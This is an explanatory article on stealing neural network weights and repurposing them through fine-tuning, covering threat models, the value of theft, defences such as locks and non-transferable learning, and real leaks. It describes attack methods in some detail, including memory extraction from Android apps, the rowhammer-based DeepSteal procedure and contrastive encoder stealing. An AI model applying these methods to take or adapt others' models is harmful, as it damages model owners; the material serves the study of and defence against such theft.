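# Repurposing stolen neural networks through transfer learning, and the defences tested against it

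## What is a stolen model, and what does it mean to repurpose it?

A stolen model is a trained neural network that someone has copied without the owner's permission. Repurposing it means adapting the copy to data or a task that the owner never trained it for, usually with a small amount of new data. The method is transfer learning, which uses a model trained on one task or dataset as the starting point for another. Engineers routinely and lawfully do this with models that their makers give away. A thief mostly gains by avoiding the expense of training. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of model stealing, lists the sources of that expense: gathering examples, having experts label them, choosing the training settings, and repeating the training run until the result is good enough.

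Zhou, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *ProDiF*, simulated a small example. An owner trains a network to recognise the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images, and installs it on a device. A thief copies the network out of the device's memory. The thief, though, wants to read digits from USPS, a different collection taken from handwriting on envelopes, and has labels for only a few hundred of them. After further training on those images, the copy recognised 93.35% of the USPS test digits. The same network trained from scratch on the same images recognised 82.96%. On a test set of 2,007 images, the theft was worth about 209 extra correct answers. (The size of the thief's dataset is not quite clear: the main text gives 5% of the USPS training set, which is about 365 images, and an appendix gives 1,000.)

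### Weights, features and domains

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic with stored numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels. The digit network has about 28 million weights. A thief who has the weights and the architecture (the arrangement of the layers) has the whole working model and can continue training it, whether the weights came from an insider or an attack on the hardware.

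*Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) splits a classifier into two parts, written as f(x) = Ω(Φ(x)). The feature extractor Φ turns an image x into a list of numbers, its features, which describe things like edges and textures. The classifier head Ω, often just the last layer, turns the features into a label. Φ holds most of the value to a thief because many of its features stay useful when the data change.

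Bao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Recent Survey of Heterogeneous Transfer Learning*, define a domain as a space of possible inputs together with a probability distribution P(x), which describes how often each kind of input occurs. A task is a set of possible labels together with P(y|x), the probability of each label y given an input x. Transfer learning uses what a model learned from a source domain and task to improve predictions on a target domain, where the domain, the task or both are different. Papers on model theft use these terms more loosely, usually with "source domain" meaning the owner's data and task together and "target domain" meaning whatever the thief wants to do instead. If the owner permits only the original use, the two are called the authorised and unauthorised domains.

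Moving from MNIST to USPS changes the inputs but not the labels. The pen strokes, scanning and original image sizes differ, but both datasets have the same ten digit classes, so the thief can keep the old head. This is domain adaptation, although Bao and colleagues warn that many writers use that term and "transfer learning" interchangeably. If the thief wanted to read letters instead, the old head would have no outputs for them, so the thief would have to replace it with a new one trained on top of the old feature extractor. *Domain Adaptation for Visual Applications* (2017) calls the switch to letters inductive transfer, and the switch to USPS, where the task stays the same, transductive transfer.

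Researchers have mostly tested defences on the easier change, where source and target share the same labels. Nine of the eleven methods for restricting transfer that Hong and colleagues catalogue assume this. Zhou and colleagues also limit their claims to target domains that are close to the source and have the same classes.

A copied model often does badly on new data until someone adapts it, even when the labels stay the same. Hong and colleagues trained classifiers with no defence on one set of digits and tested them on another without changing them. On test data, the classifiers averaged 97.7% accuracy on the source digits (source accuracy) and 56.0% on the target digits (target accuracy). Fine-tuning closes much of such a gap. The thief continues training the copied model on target data, adjusting either all the weights or only those in the head.

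### What the thief wants, and what the thief has

Zhou and colleagues describe two goals a thief may have. The first is to use the model unchanged on the source domain, which takes no further work. A stolen MNIST digit classifier, for example, has the same 99.03% accuracy on MNIST as the owner's. The second is to transfer the model to a different domain. A defence against one use may not prevent the other, so measuring how badly a stolen model performs its original task does not show whether it can be transferred. In their threat model, the thief has the architecture and weights, knows the source domain, and can fine-tune the model on a small labelled set from the target domain.

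The thief may not have labels for the target data, since labels cost money and avoiding that expense may be the reason for stealing a model. Hong and colleagues consider it more realistic to assume that the thief has target images but no labels. Source-free domain adaptation is designed for this situation. It adapts a trained model using only unlabelled target data, without the original training data. The original and target domains must share all or most of their classes, because the model can't learn the name of a new class from unlabelled images.

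A thief might also have some source data but no target data. Source data is of little use for transferring an ordinary model. But if the owner has trained the model to fail on other domains, further training on source data can sometimes undo that restriction, so Hong and colleagues test for this separately.

The weakest position is query access, where the thief can send inputs to an online service and see the answers but never gets the weights. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, describe the usual attack, in which the thief collects inputs, has the owner's model label them, and trains a substitute model on the result. Most of the experiments they reviewed used fewer than 50,000 queries, though attacks that used no real images often needed millions. The substitute imitates the original's answers but may not have its internal features. Oliynyk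 and colleagues cite an attempt by Gudibande and colleagues to imitate ChatGPT by fine-tuning open language models on its outputs. The imitations picked up ChatGPT's style but stayed well behind it in factual accuracy. Results about query theft therefore do not directly apply to a thief with the weights, who has the original's features from the start.

Two terms in this literature are easy to confuse. "Target" refers to the victim's model in papers on query theft ("target model"), but to the thief's new data in transfer learning ("target domain"). "Model extraction" can mean either copying a model by querying a service or reading its weights out of memory.

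### When theft pays

A defence paper typically reports how far the accuracy of the stolen copy falls. That number means little without three comparisons, all made with the same target data:

- (a) an unprotected copy of the same model, fine-tuned;
- (b) a new network trained from scratch, the from-scratch baseline;
- (c) a freely available pre-trained model, fine-tuned.

Comparison (a) separates the effect of the defence from the difficulty of the target domain. If an undefended copy reaches only 60%, a defence that holds the copy to 55% has achieved little. Comparisons (b) and (c) show what the thief could get without stealing anything, and the thief will choose the better of the two. The benefit of theft is therefore only the margin of (a) over the better of (b) and (c).

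A defence can take away at most the same margin. Let A be the accuracy of the unprotected copy, S that of a model trained from scratch, F that of the free model and D that of the defended copy. A thief facing a defence picks the best remaining option, which has accuracy max(D, S, F). The thief therefore loses A − max(D, S, F) in accuracy, which cannot exceed A − max(S, F) however small D becomes.

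Some invented round numbers make the point. None of the figures in this table comes from an experiment.

| Invented accuracy on the target data | Only unrelated free models exist | A closely related free model exists | A better free model exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Unprotected stolen copy, fine-tuned | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| (b) New network from scratch | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| (c) Free pre-trained model, fine-tuned | 65% | 85% | 92% |
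| Most that a defence can take away | 20 points | 5 points | nothing |

If a defence cuts the stolen copy's accuracy to 10%, the owner can truthfully report a fall of 80 points. In the middle column, however, the thief can delete the copy and fine-tune the free model to reach 85%, a loss of five points. A much weaker defence that left the copy at 87% would lower the thief's accuracy by three points, more than half as much. In the last column, the thief never had a reason to steal the model for this purpose.

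Published results show the same gap between the reported fall in accuracy and the thief's loss. Across six pairs of digit datasets, Zhou and colleagues report that fine-tuned copies of defended models scored an average of 74.65 points below fine-tuned copies of unprotected ones, while networks trained from scratch scored only 13.09 points below. A thief who notices that the copy is useless can train a new network from scratch, so the defence took away at most about 13 points. The loss may be smaller still, since the thief could instead fine-tune a free pre-trained model on the same images, and Zhou and colleagues give no figure for that. The same reasoning applies to a thief who wants the original task. The stolen model scored 99.03% on MNIST, and a network trained from scratch on 5% of the training data reached 79.18%, so disabling the stolen model takes away at most 20 points.

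How much accuracy a thief gains from a stolen model depends heavily on how much target data the thief has. A network that the owner trained on USPS in the ordinary way scored 95.61% on USPS, slightly more than the adapted MNIST copy. With enough labels, then, stealing the MNIST model would not have improved accuracy. The theft let the thief get close to that score with a small fraction of the labels, which is the only reason many thieves would want the model.

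Researchers leave out comparison (c) most often, and it can matter most. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) points out that Knockoff nets, a well-known query attack, assumes the thief already has a pre-trained image classifier to build the copy on. *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021) measured how much that pre-training contributes. On Caltech256, a dataset of photographs in 256 categories, the victim's model scored 78.4%. A copy made with 10,000 queries scored 78.1% when it started from a model pre-trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. Copies that started with no pre-training scored roughly 20 to 22%, so the victim's answers were not enough by themselves. The experiment does not show how well the free pre-trained model would have scored with ordinary labels and no victim, which is the result needed for comparison (c). Other studies do little to fill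 this gap, as 29 of the 47 papers on stealing image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed in 2025 do not state which weights the copy started from.

A model trained on ImageNet is an unusually good starting point for photographs of everyday objects. *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* notes that for some commercially critical tasks even the training data are confidential. A thief may find no free model that comes close for those tasks, so the margin, and with it the possible value of a defence, should be largest there. Hardly any thief could afford to train a large language model from scratch, so (b) can be set aside, but capable open models are free to download, which makes (c) hard to beat. A stolen language model is worth repurposing to the extent that it outperforms the best open one after the same fine-tuning.

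Accuracy is only a proxy for cost, which is what matters to the thief. A defence could leave the final accuracy unchanged and still make the stolen model slow or expensive to adapt. But costs are hard to compare directly. Oliynyk and colleagues consider it an open question how much it costs to create a model from scratch, and therefore whether an attack is cheap by comparison.

### Four families of defence

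Locks make the copied weights useless without a missing piece, which the owner protects with a key or keeps in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor that the device's user cannot read. Non-transferable learning trains the model to be accurate on the source domain and to fail on others. Non-fine-tunable learning aims to keep the model inaccurate on a restricted domain even after a thief has fine-tuned it there. Ownership tests check a suspicious model for a watermark (a mark the owner deliberately added) or a fingerprint (a distinctive trait the owner's model already had) to show that it came from the owner's model.

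The ceiling worked out above applies to the first three defences, which all try to lower the accuracy a thief can reach. An ownership test does not change the copy's accuracy. How useful it is depends on whether the evidence survives the adaptation and on what the owner can then do with it.

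## How do model weights get out, and have leaked models been adapted?

The thief in the digit example copied the network from a device's memory, which is one of several ways to take a model. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on models inside phones and other devices, groups these attacks by what the attacker can reach. An attacker can unpack the app's files, read the device's memory while the model runs, eavesdrop on the hardware (its timing, power use or memory traffic), or send the model inputs and learn from the answers. Unpacking files or reading memory usually yields the whole model. Eavesdropping often yields only part of it, and querying yields a new model that imitates the original.

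A thief can fine-tune any network whose weights they hold, including an imitation of the owner's. How much of the owner's training the network retains varies with how the thief obtained it.

### Copying the file or the memory

An app that runs a model offline has to store the weights on the phone. For *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), Sun, Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores and found 1,468 that contained models. In 602 of these (41%), the developer had not encrypted the model, so anyone could get the weights by downloading the app and unzipping it. Developers had encrypted the models in 26% of the Google Play apps that contained them, compared with 66% at the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant.

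Encryption protects the file in storage, but the phone usually has to decrypt the model to run it. Sun and colleagues built a tool that inserts code into a running app and copies large blocks of memory just before the app releases them. The tool then searches the blocks for typical layer names, such as "conv1" and "relu". If the format is unfamiliar, it looks for a block the same size as the encrypted file. They kept the method simple to show what a moderately skilled attacker could do on their own phone.

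The tool recovered 18 distinct models, which affected 347 apps because many developers license the same model from the same supplier. Adding the 602 unprotected apps brings the total to 949, about 65% of all the apps with models. The paper also reports that 66% of protected apps leaked, but the conference slides by Sun and colleagues show that this is a share of the encrypted apps they analysed, not of all encrypted apps. The researchers contacted twelve major vendors, and five replied. Two had not known about the leakage or its impact, and two knew but had no good solution.

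Later studies have looked at more apps, though their figures are hard to compare. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) found 1,883 models in 334 iPhone apps. Apple's Core ML does not share trained weights with third parties, so finding a Core ML model does not mean it can be copied. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2024 study of 210,000 Android apps with an attack effectiveness of 48.81% overall and 33.83% for unique cases, but its table does not define what the percentages count. It also lists DeMistify, a study that reached 82.73% "reuse" across 1,511 apps, but classes it as black-box stealing, so the result does not establish that an attacker could read the weights and train them further.

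Even an exact copy may need work before a thief can adapt it. Tsiatsikas and colleagues point out that TensorFlow Lite and many other mobile frameworks compile models into a form that can make predictions but can't do backpropagation, the calculation used to adjust weights during training. The thief must first rebuild a trainable network from the compiled one. *THEMIS* (2025) reports that, in a pilot study of several real apps, an earlier memory-extraction method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Some of the recovered models lacked descriptions of their inputs and outputs or instructions for preparing the data. In other cases, the app used an unknown decryption routine and the memory that should have held the model was empty.

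All these studies measure how many models someone could take. They don't measure how many were stolen, or how many of those someone retrained for another purpose.

### Reading weights through the hardware

Most hardware eavesdropping gives the thief much less to work with. Of the fourteen attacks of this kind that Nayan and colleagues list, five recover only the architecture, so the thief still has to train the network from scratch. Another recovers the whole model from unencrypted traffic between the processor and the graphics card. Nayan and colleagues could reproduce only two of the fourteen, mostly because the code for the others was not public.

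One of those two was *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021), which recovers many of the weights' individual bits and fills in the rest by training. The paper assumes that the attacker can run an ordinary program on the same machine as the victim's model, knows the architecture and has about 8% of the labelled training data, but can't see the model's answers.

The attack uses a fault in memory chips called rowhammer, in which repeatedly reading one row of memory cells can flip a bit in a neighbouring row from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Whether a vulnerable cell flips depends on the bits directly above and below it. The attacker therefore arranges three rows so that the vulnerable cell is in the middle row, the victim's data are in one outer row, and the attacker's own data fill the other two. Suppose the vulnerable cell holds a 0 and the attacker's cell in the other outer row holds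 a 1. After hammering, the attacker reads only their own memory and infers that the victim's bit is 1 if the middle cell flipped and 0 if it did not.

Each arrangement exposes only a few bits, so the attacker has to keep moving the victim's weights:

1. The attacker fills most of the machine's memory, which pushes the victim's data out to disk.
2. The attacker frees selected locations beside vulnerable cells.
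3. When the model next runs, the operating system loads the weights into those locations.
4. The attacker hammers the rows, records which cells flip, and starts again.

Rakin and colleagues tried this on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million eight-bit weights. After about 4,000 rounds, they had recovered more than 90% of the leading bits in almost every layer, and all eight bits for 55% to 63% of the weights. The attack took 10.4 days when it focused on leading bits and 17.3 days when it targeted every bit.

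The leading bit is the most useful because it narrows the possible values most. If a weight can lie anywhere from −128 to 127, for example, the leading bit gives its sign. A positive weight must lie between 0 and 127, and the next bit halves that range again. The attacker builds a substitute network from this partial information. Fully recovered weights keep their exact values. Partly recovered weights start at the middle of their possible range, and weights with no known leading bit start at random. The attacker then trains the network on the small labelled dataset to minimise

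L + λ Σ ‖W − W_mean‖

where L is the usual error on the labelled images, W is the weights in a layer, and W_mean is the midpoints of their possible ranges. The sum runs over the layers. The second term pulls the partly known weights towards their midpoints, and λ sets how strongly.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the victim's ResNet-18 scored 93.16%. A network with the same architecture but none of the stolen bits scored 72.68% after training on the same 4,096 images as the substitute. The substitute scored 88.65% with only the leading bits and 89.15% with all the recovered bits. An attacker who stopped after 1,500 rounds reached 77.0% at best.

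The gain over the 72.68% baseline is large partly because the baseline is weak. On a different network, WideResNet-28, Rakin and colleagues compared DeepSteal with better ways of training on limited data. DeepSteal scored 90.35%, while RandAugment, which trains on randomly altered versions of the images, scored 87.4% without any stolen weights. Another method, MixMatch, scored 93.2%, higher than DeepSteal. Rakin and colleagues reasonably reply that an attacker could combine such methods with the stolen bits, but theft seems to add closer to 3 points than 16. The gain also depends on the task. On German traffic signs, the network trained without stolen bits scored 98.67%, and DeepSteal added less than a point. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, DeepSteal raised accuracy from 32.81% to 59.8%.

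The substitute is an ordinary network, so a thief could fine-tune it on a new domain. However, these scores all come from the victim's original task and don't measure how well approximate weights would transfer. The recovered features might be useful elsewhere despite the missing bits, but that would need a separate test.

### Copying an encoder by asking it questions

Querying a classifier may reveal little about its features, but some companies sell features directly. Their services run an encoder, which is a feature extractor Φ without a head Ω. Customers send an image or text, get back its features (called an embedding), and train their own classifiers on these embeddings. Since customers pay for features that work on many tasks, a good copy of the encoder is useful for many tasks too.

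In *Can't Steal?*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) attacked image encoders of this kind. Their simplest attack sends images to the service and trains a surrogate encoder to reproduce each embedding separately. Their improved version, Cont-Steal, also uses the relations between images. It alters each image in two different ways, then gives one version to the surrogate and the other to the victim encoder. Training pulls the surrogate's embedding towards the victim's embedding of the same image and pushes it away from the embeddings of other images.

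Write Sᵢ for the surrogate's embedding of image i, Tᵢ for the victim's, and s(a, b) for a score that grows with the similarity of two embeddings. For each image, the training minimises

−log [ s(Sᵢ, Tᵢ) / ( Σₖ s(Sᵢ, Tₖ) + Σₖ≠ᵢ s(Sᵢ, Sₖ) ) ]

The fraction is large when the surrogate matches the victim on image i and keeps that image distinct from the rest of the batch. The simpler attack can roughly match each embedding and still fail to keep the images distinct.

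To test the copies, Sha and colleagues froze each encoder, trained a single new layer on top, and measured accuracy on a downstream task. One victim model was trained on CIFAR-10, and the thief queried it with images from STL10, a different photograph collection. On STL10 classification, the Cont-Steal copy reached 71.4% and the simpler copy 45.7%, compared with about 73% for the victim. This resembles the situation of a thief with a new domain, since the owner had not used STL10.

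Another experiment gave the thief favourable data and tested the copied encoder on four tasks:

| Downstream task | Victim's encoder | Cont-Steal copy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 86.4% | 76.9% |
| STL10 photographs | 72.1% | 70.2% |
| Street-view house numbers | 50.1% | 53.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 85.7% | 81.3% |

The victim's encoder in that experiment carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that makes classifiers built on the encoder give a chosen wrong answer. The pattern worked at least 99.8% of the time on the original and between 3% and 30% of the time on the copies. An unmarked encoder gave the same answer about 10% of the time by chance, so the watermark would have been poor evidence of copying. Adding noise to the embeddings did not help the owner much either. In one test, noise that cut the copy's accuracy from 72.9% to 41.0% also cut the paying customers' accuracy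 from 73.4% to 9.8%.

Training a victim's encoder with the SimCLR method took 20 hours and cost $58.68 in computing, while copying it took 37 minutes and cost $11.83, including $10 for queries. These encoders were small, so the thief saved only about $47. The saving could be much larger for a commercial encoder, although the thief might then need more queries and a larger surrogate.

### Leaked weights that people adapted

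The best-known leaks came from break-ins and from people with authorised access, and none required memory faults. In October 2022, someone broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a subscription service for generating stories and anime-style pictures, and its image model began circulating online. The company confirmed the breach and the loss of proprietary software. Hobbyists trained the leaked model further on particular characters and drawing styles, and blended its weights with those of other models to make new ones. NovelAI had built the model by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, which was free to download. The leak therefore added only NovelAI's own training, which a thief would otherwise have had to repeat.

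In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. Within about a week, someone had posted the files publicly. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and it sent takedown requests to sites that hosted the files. Many adapted versions followed. The best known is Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made for less than $600 by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers.

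The Stanford team built Alpaca openly and treated Meta's licence as binding, so it is not a case of stolen weights. But the leak let people who had never applied to Meta follow the same method. It is often impossible to tell whether a later model started from the licensed download or the leaked one, because the files were the same.

In January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a language model called Miqu. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older Mistral model, which the company had trained starting from Meta's Llama 2. The leaked files were compressed for running the model, not for training it. Within a few days, users had converted them back into a trainable format, with some loss of precision. They then fine-tuned the result to make models such as Senku-70B.

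These cases show that people adapt leaked weights quickly. They are weaker evidence of how much the theft was worth, because NovelAI's model and Miqu were both built on free models that the same people could have fine-tuned instead.

Other practices can look like adapting stolen weights. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different app companies used the same model licence, including one licence shared by twelve companies. They consider illegal use likely in these cases, but the companies were running the models for their original purpose, so they may have breached a licence without adapting anything. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights deliberately. As CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains, anyone can then modify them, so fine-tuning such a model within its licence is not theft. Distillation,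 which trains a new model on another model's outputs, can break a service's terms but does not take its weights. OpenAI complained of this kind of copying in January 2025, when it said it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models.

Some leaks reveal information about a model but not its weights. In March 2026 a wrong setting in Anthropic's publishing system exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including drafts announcing an unreleased model, Claude Mythos. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed it was testing a new model, but mentions no loss of weights or unauthorised adaptation.

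## Why does a pre-trained model need so little new data?

The model has already learned much of what the target domain requires from training on the source domain. A network trained to read one collection of digits has learned to detect edges, strokes and loops, which also help it read another. It only has to learn how to adjust and combine those features from the thief's few hundred labelled images, whereas a network that starts from random weights has to learn the features from them too. This feature reuse is the main reason transfer learning works, although experiments have found that other factors also contribute.

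### The gain on digits

Adapting a stolen MNIST model to USPS was one of six cases that Zhou and colleagues tested using MNIST, USPS and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). In each case, the thief had 5% of the target training data and the stolen model had no defence.

| Source and target | Stolen model, fine-tuned | Trained from scratch | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 93.35% | 82.96% | 10.39 |
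| MNIST to SVHN | 81.53% | 68.35% | 13.18 |
| USPS to MNIST | 93.20% | 79.18% | 14.02 |
| USPS to SVHN | 81.97% | 68.35% | 13.62 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 94.78% | 79.18% | 15.60 |
| SVHN to USPS | 94.67% | 82.96% | 11.71 |

The gains average 13.09 points, as mentioned earlier. For MNIST to USPS, starting from the stolen weights cut the error rate from 17.04% to 6.65%, removing about 61% of the mistakes. The owner's choice of dataset made little difference. For example, the two models adapted to SVHN were within half a point of each other.

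These gains may be overstated. The from-scratch score of 79.18% on MNIST is low for a network trained on 3,000 images (5% of the training set), since much simpler classifiers usually pass 90% with that many. A thief who chose a smaller network or tuned the training would probably score higher from scratch. Zhou and colleagues also don't report how much the results in either column vary over repeated runs, so small differences between pairs may be noise.

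### Which layers carry over

Networks trained on photographs nearly always learn the same kind of first layer, which detects stripes at various angles and blobs of colour. The last layer has one output per class, so it must be specific to the task. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured how the layers in between change from general to specific:

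1. They split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet at random into halves A and B, each with about 645,000 images.
2. They trained an eight-layer network on each half.
3. They copied the first n layers of network A into a new network and froze them, so that further training could not change them.
4. They gave the remaining layers random weights and trained those layers on B.

They repeated this for every n from 1 to 7 and compared the results with the network trained entirely on B, which reached 62.5% accuracy. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy dropped slightly with three copied layers and more with four to seven.

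The change of task caused only part of that drop. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from network B, froze them, and retrained the rest on B again. Accuracy still fell when they split the network in the middle, especially at layers four and five. Neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during the original training, and new upper layers could not restore that fit while the lower ones were frozen. Losing this fit caused most of the transfer loss at layers three to five, while features too specific to A caused most of it at layers six and seven.

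Fine-tuning the copied layers removed the problem. The resulting networks beat the one trained only on B by an average of 1.6%, or 2.1% when at least five layers were copied. Longer training does not explain the improvement, because control networks trained for just as long did not show it. The earlier training on A therefore helped a little even with 645,000 target images.

Yosinski and colleagues also split ImageNet into man-made objects and natural things, to make the two tasks as different as the dataset allowed. With seven layers copied and frozen, accuracy fell by 25 points, compared with 8 for the random split. The copied features were still much better than random weights. When the first three or more layers were frozen with random weights, the network did little better than guessing.

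Another of their experiments shows how much data the same kind of network needs without pre-training. Trained from scratch on all 1,000 classes, it scored 55.2% with up to 1,300 images per class and 38.4% with 250. With 100 images per class, or 100,000 in total, it scored 0.1%, which is chance. That last run failed to converge, and different settings might have improved the result.

### What fine-tuning keeps

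In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang asked why transfer also helps when the new images look nothing like the old ones. They took a network trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on photographs, clip art, quick line drawings and chest X-rays. The gain over training from scratch was largest for photographs, as feature reuse would predict, but the drawings and X-rays benefited too.

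To separate the causes, the researchers cut the target images into square blocks and shuffled the blocks. Smaller blocks destroy more of the shapes but leave the overall mix of pixel values unchanged. As the blocks got smaller, the relative gain from pre-training fell on photographs and clip art but not on line drawings. Pre-trained networks kept learning at a fairly steady speed as the blocks shrank, while networks that started from random weights slowed drastically. Some of the benefit therefore comes from weights that suit the basic statistics of images, whatever the images show. A thief whose target images look very different from the original training images might still save training time, even if the final accuracy hardly improves.

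Neyshabur and colleagues then compared the networks' features, using a similarity score that approaches 1 when two layers represent images in the same way. For chest X-rays, the fine-tuned network's first layer scored 0.62 against the original ImageNet network, and its last group of layers scored 0.05, so fine-tuning had kept much of the early processing and largely replaced the late features. Two networks fine-tuned separately from the same weights had similar features in most layers, while a fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch had almost nothing in common, even though both were accurate.

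The weights also moved only a short way during fine-tuning. On photographs, two fine-tuned networks ended up 193 units apart, compared with 815 for two networks trained from scratch. The difference was much smaller on X-rays, where the distances were 200 and 255. When Neyshabur and colleagues averaged the weights of two fine-tuned networks in varying proportions, every blend worked about as well as the originals, while blends of two networks trained from scratch did badly. Pre-training seems to put the weights in a broad region of good solutions, and fine-tuning only has to move them within it.

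A thief may not need the finished model. Fine-tuning from a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through pre-training) could match the accuracy of fine-tuning from the final weights, provided the checkpoint came late enough. The gain in accuracy levelled off by the tenth pass through the ImageNet data for line drawings, but kept growing until about the sixtieth for photographs and clip art.

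How much of the network the thief changes also depends on how much data they have. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) found that with more target data, fine-tuning altered layers closer to the input. The transferred weights changed least where transfer helped most. New features can also form quickly. In *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020), a network pre-trained on ImageNet began to show recognisable face detectors after training on only 100 to 600 images of celebrities. The original network's higher layers rarely contained similar patterns, so most of these detectors were new, although some had developed directly from older ones in the middle layers.

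### How related must the tasks be?

These experiments compare tasks that seem similar to varying degrees, but none of them controlled the relationship exactly. Mohamud and Brink (2025) did so in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, using images of two digits side by side. They used a setting, β, to control how strongly the digits were correlated, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly correlated). They trained a network to name the left digit, then froze everything except the output layer and retrained that layer to name the right digit.

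Accuracy on the right digit rose steadily with β. Even at β = 0, when the original task did not require the right half of the image, the new output layer was more accurate than the 10% expected from guessing. The original network's random starting weights had carried some information about the right digit through to the last layer, and training had not removed it.

Mohamud and Brink then tried to remove it by setting every weight that read the right half to zero before the original training. Training moved those weights only slightly, but the retrained output layer still reached about 49% when both digits came from MNIST and 69% when an MNIST digit sat beside a house number. With a house number on the right, it reached only 19% to 20%. A model trained for one narrow task may therefore contain features that serve an unrelated one, even if its owner tried to prevent this.

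When the digits were weakly related, keeping only the lower layers and retraining the rest worked better, which fits what Yosinski and colleagues found. However, the second task had plenty of data, with 60,000 freshly sampled images in each pass, so the experiment does not show how few images a thief would need.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do when someone moves it to a new domain without changing it. Write ε_S(h) for the error rate of a classifier h on the source domain and ε_T(h) for its error rate on the target domain. Then

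ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d + λ

The term d measures the distance between the domains. Two classifiers of the same type, such as two settings of the same network's weights, may disagree at different rates on source and target inputs, and d is the largest gap between those rates for any pair. (Ben-David and colleagues define their distance as twice d, so the usual formula halves it.) The term λ is the lowest total error, ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), that any single classifier h* of that type can achieve.

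If h is wrong about a target input, either h* is wrong about it too or the two classifiers disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate is at most d higher than their rate of disagreement on the source. Wherever they disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong, so the source rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities proves the bound.

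ε_S(h) is small if the stolen model does well at its original task. The distance d is smaller for targets whose inputs resemble the owner's, and it depends only on inputs, so the thief can look for a close target before paying for labels. The last term, λ, is large when the two domains need contradictory answers. Suppose the thief's images are identical to MNIST but each label is the next digit up, so that a 3 is labelled 4. Then d is zero, but every classifier must get each image wrong in at least one of the two domains, so λ is 100%. The unchanged model would be useless for the thief's task, although a thief with a few labels could fix it by renaming the outputs.

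The undefended digit classifiers that Hong and colleagues tested had an average error rate of 2.3% on the source and 44.0% on the target, so d + λ must average at least about 42 percentage points. One network can probably learn to read both sets of digits well, which would make λ small, so most of that sum is likely to be distance.

The same inequality applies if the inputs are the features Φ(x) instead of the images, and h is only the classifier head. Then d is small when the features have a similar distribution in both domains, which is why domain-invariant features are valuable to a thief. The features must also keep enough information to tell the classes apart. A feature extractor that gave the same output for every image would make d zero, but λ would be large because no head could classify the images from that output.

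Other versions divide the error differently. A typical one, in *When is Fine-Tuning Scalable?* (Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), uses the error on the source training examples, a term that shrinks as the number of those examples grows, and a distance between the domains. It has no λ because its distance compares inputs and labels together, which already takes contradictory labels into account. All such bounds are upper limits on the error, so a large value does not mean that transfer will fail. None of them accounts for what the thief gains by training on target labels.

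### Why a few parameters can be enough

With a large model, a thief can leave nearly all the weights as they are. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested how few adjustable numbers fine-tuning needs. They wrote the adapted weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the pre-trained weights, z is a short list of numbers, and P is a fixed random matrix that spreads z across all the weights. Training changes only z. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest length of z that gives a good result, which they set at 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, 200 numbers were enough on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Larger models tended to need fewer numbers, and so did models with more pre-training. Pre-training appears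 to leave the model so close to a solution for many tasks that a small move, even in random directions, can reach one.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, turns this into a practical method. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced it in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have 65,536 weights, or 1/256 as many. Hu and colleagues report that LoRA cut the number of trained weights in GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, by a factor of up to 10,000 and did about as well as full fine-tuning or better. Training then needs far less memory, because the training method stores extra values only for the weights it updates.

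Kratsios and colleagues prove that something similar can work in a much simpler model. In one illustration, an 8-by-8 grid has 64 cells but only four shades of grey. Learning the picture from scratch means working out which cells share a shade and what the four shades are. If a new picture keeps the same groups and changes only the shades, the model can keep the grouping and relearn four numbers instead of 64. The guarantee depends on the two tasks sharing this structure, and a thief would not usually know whether they do.

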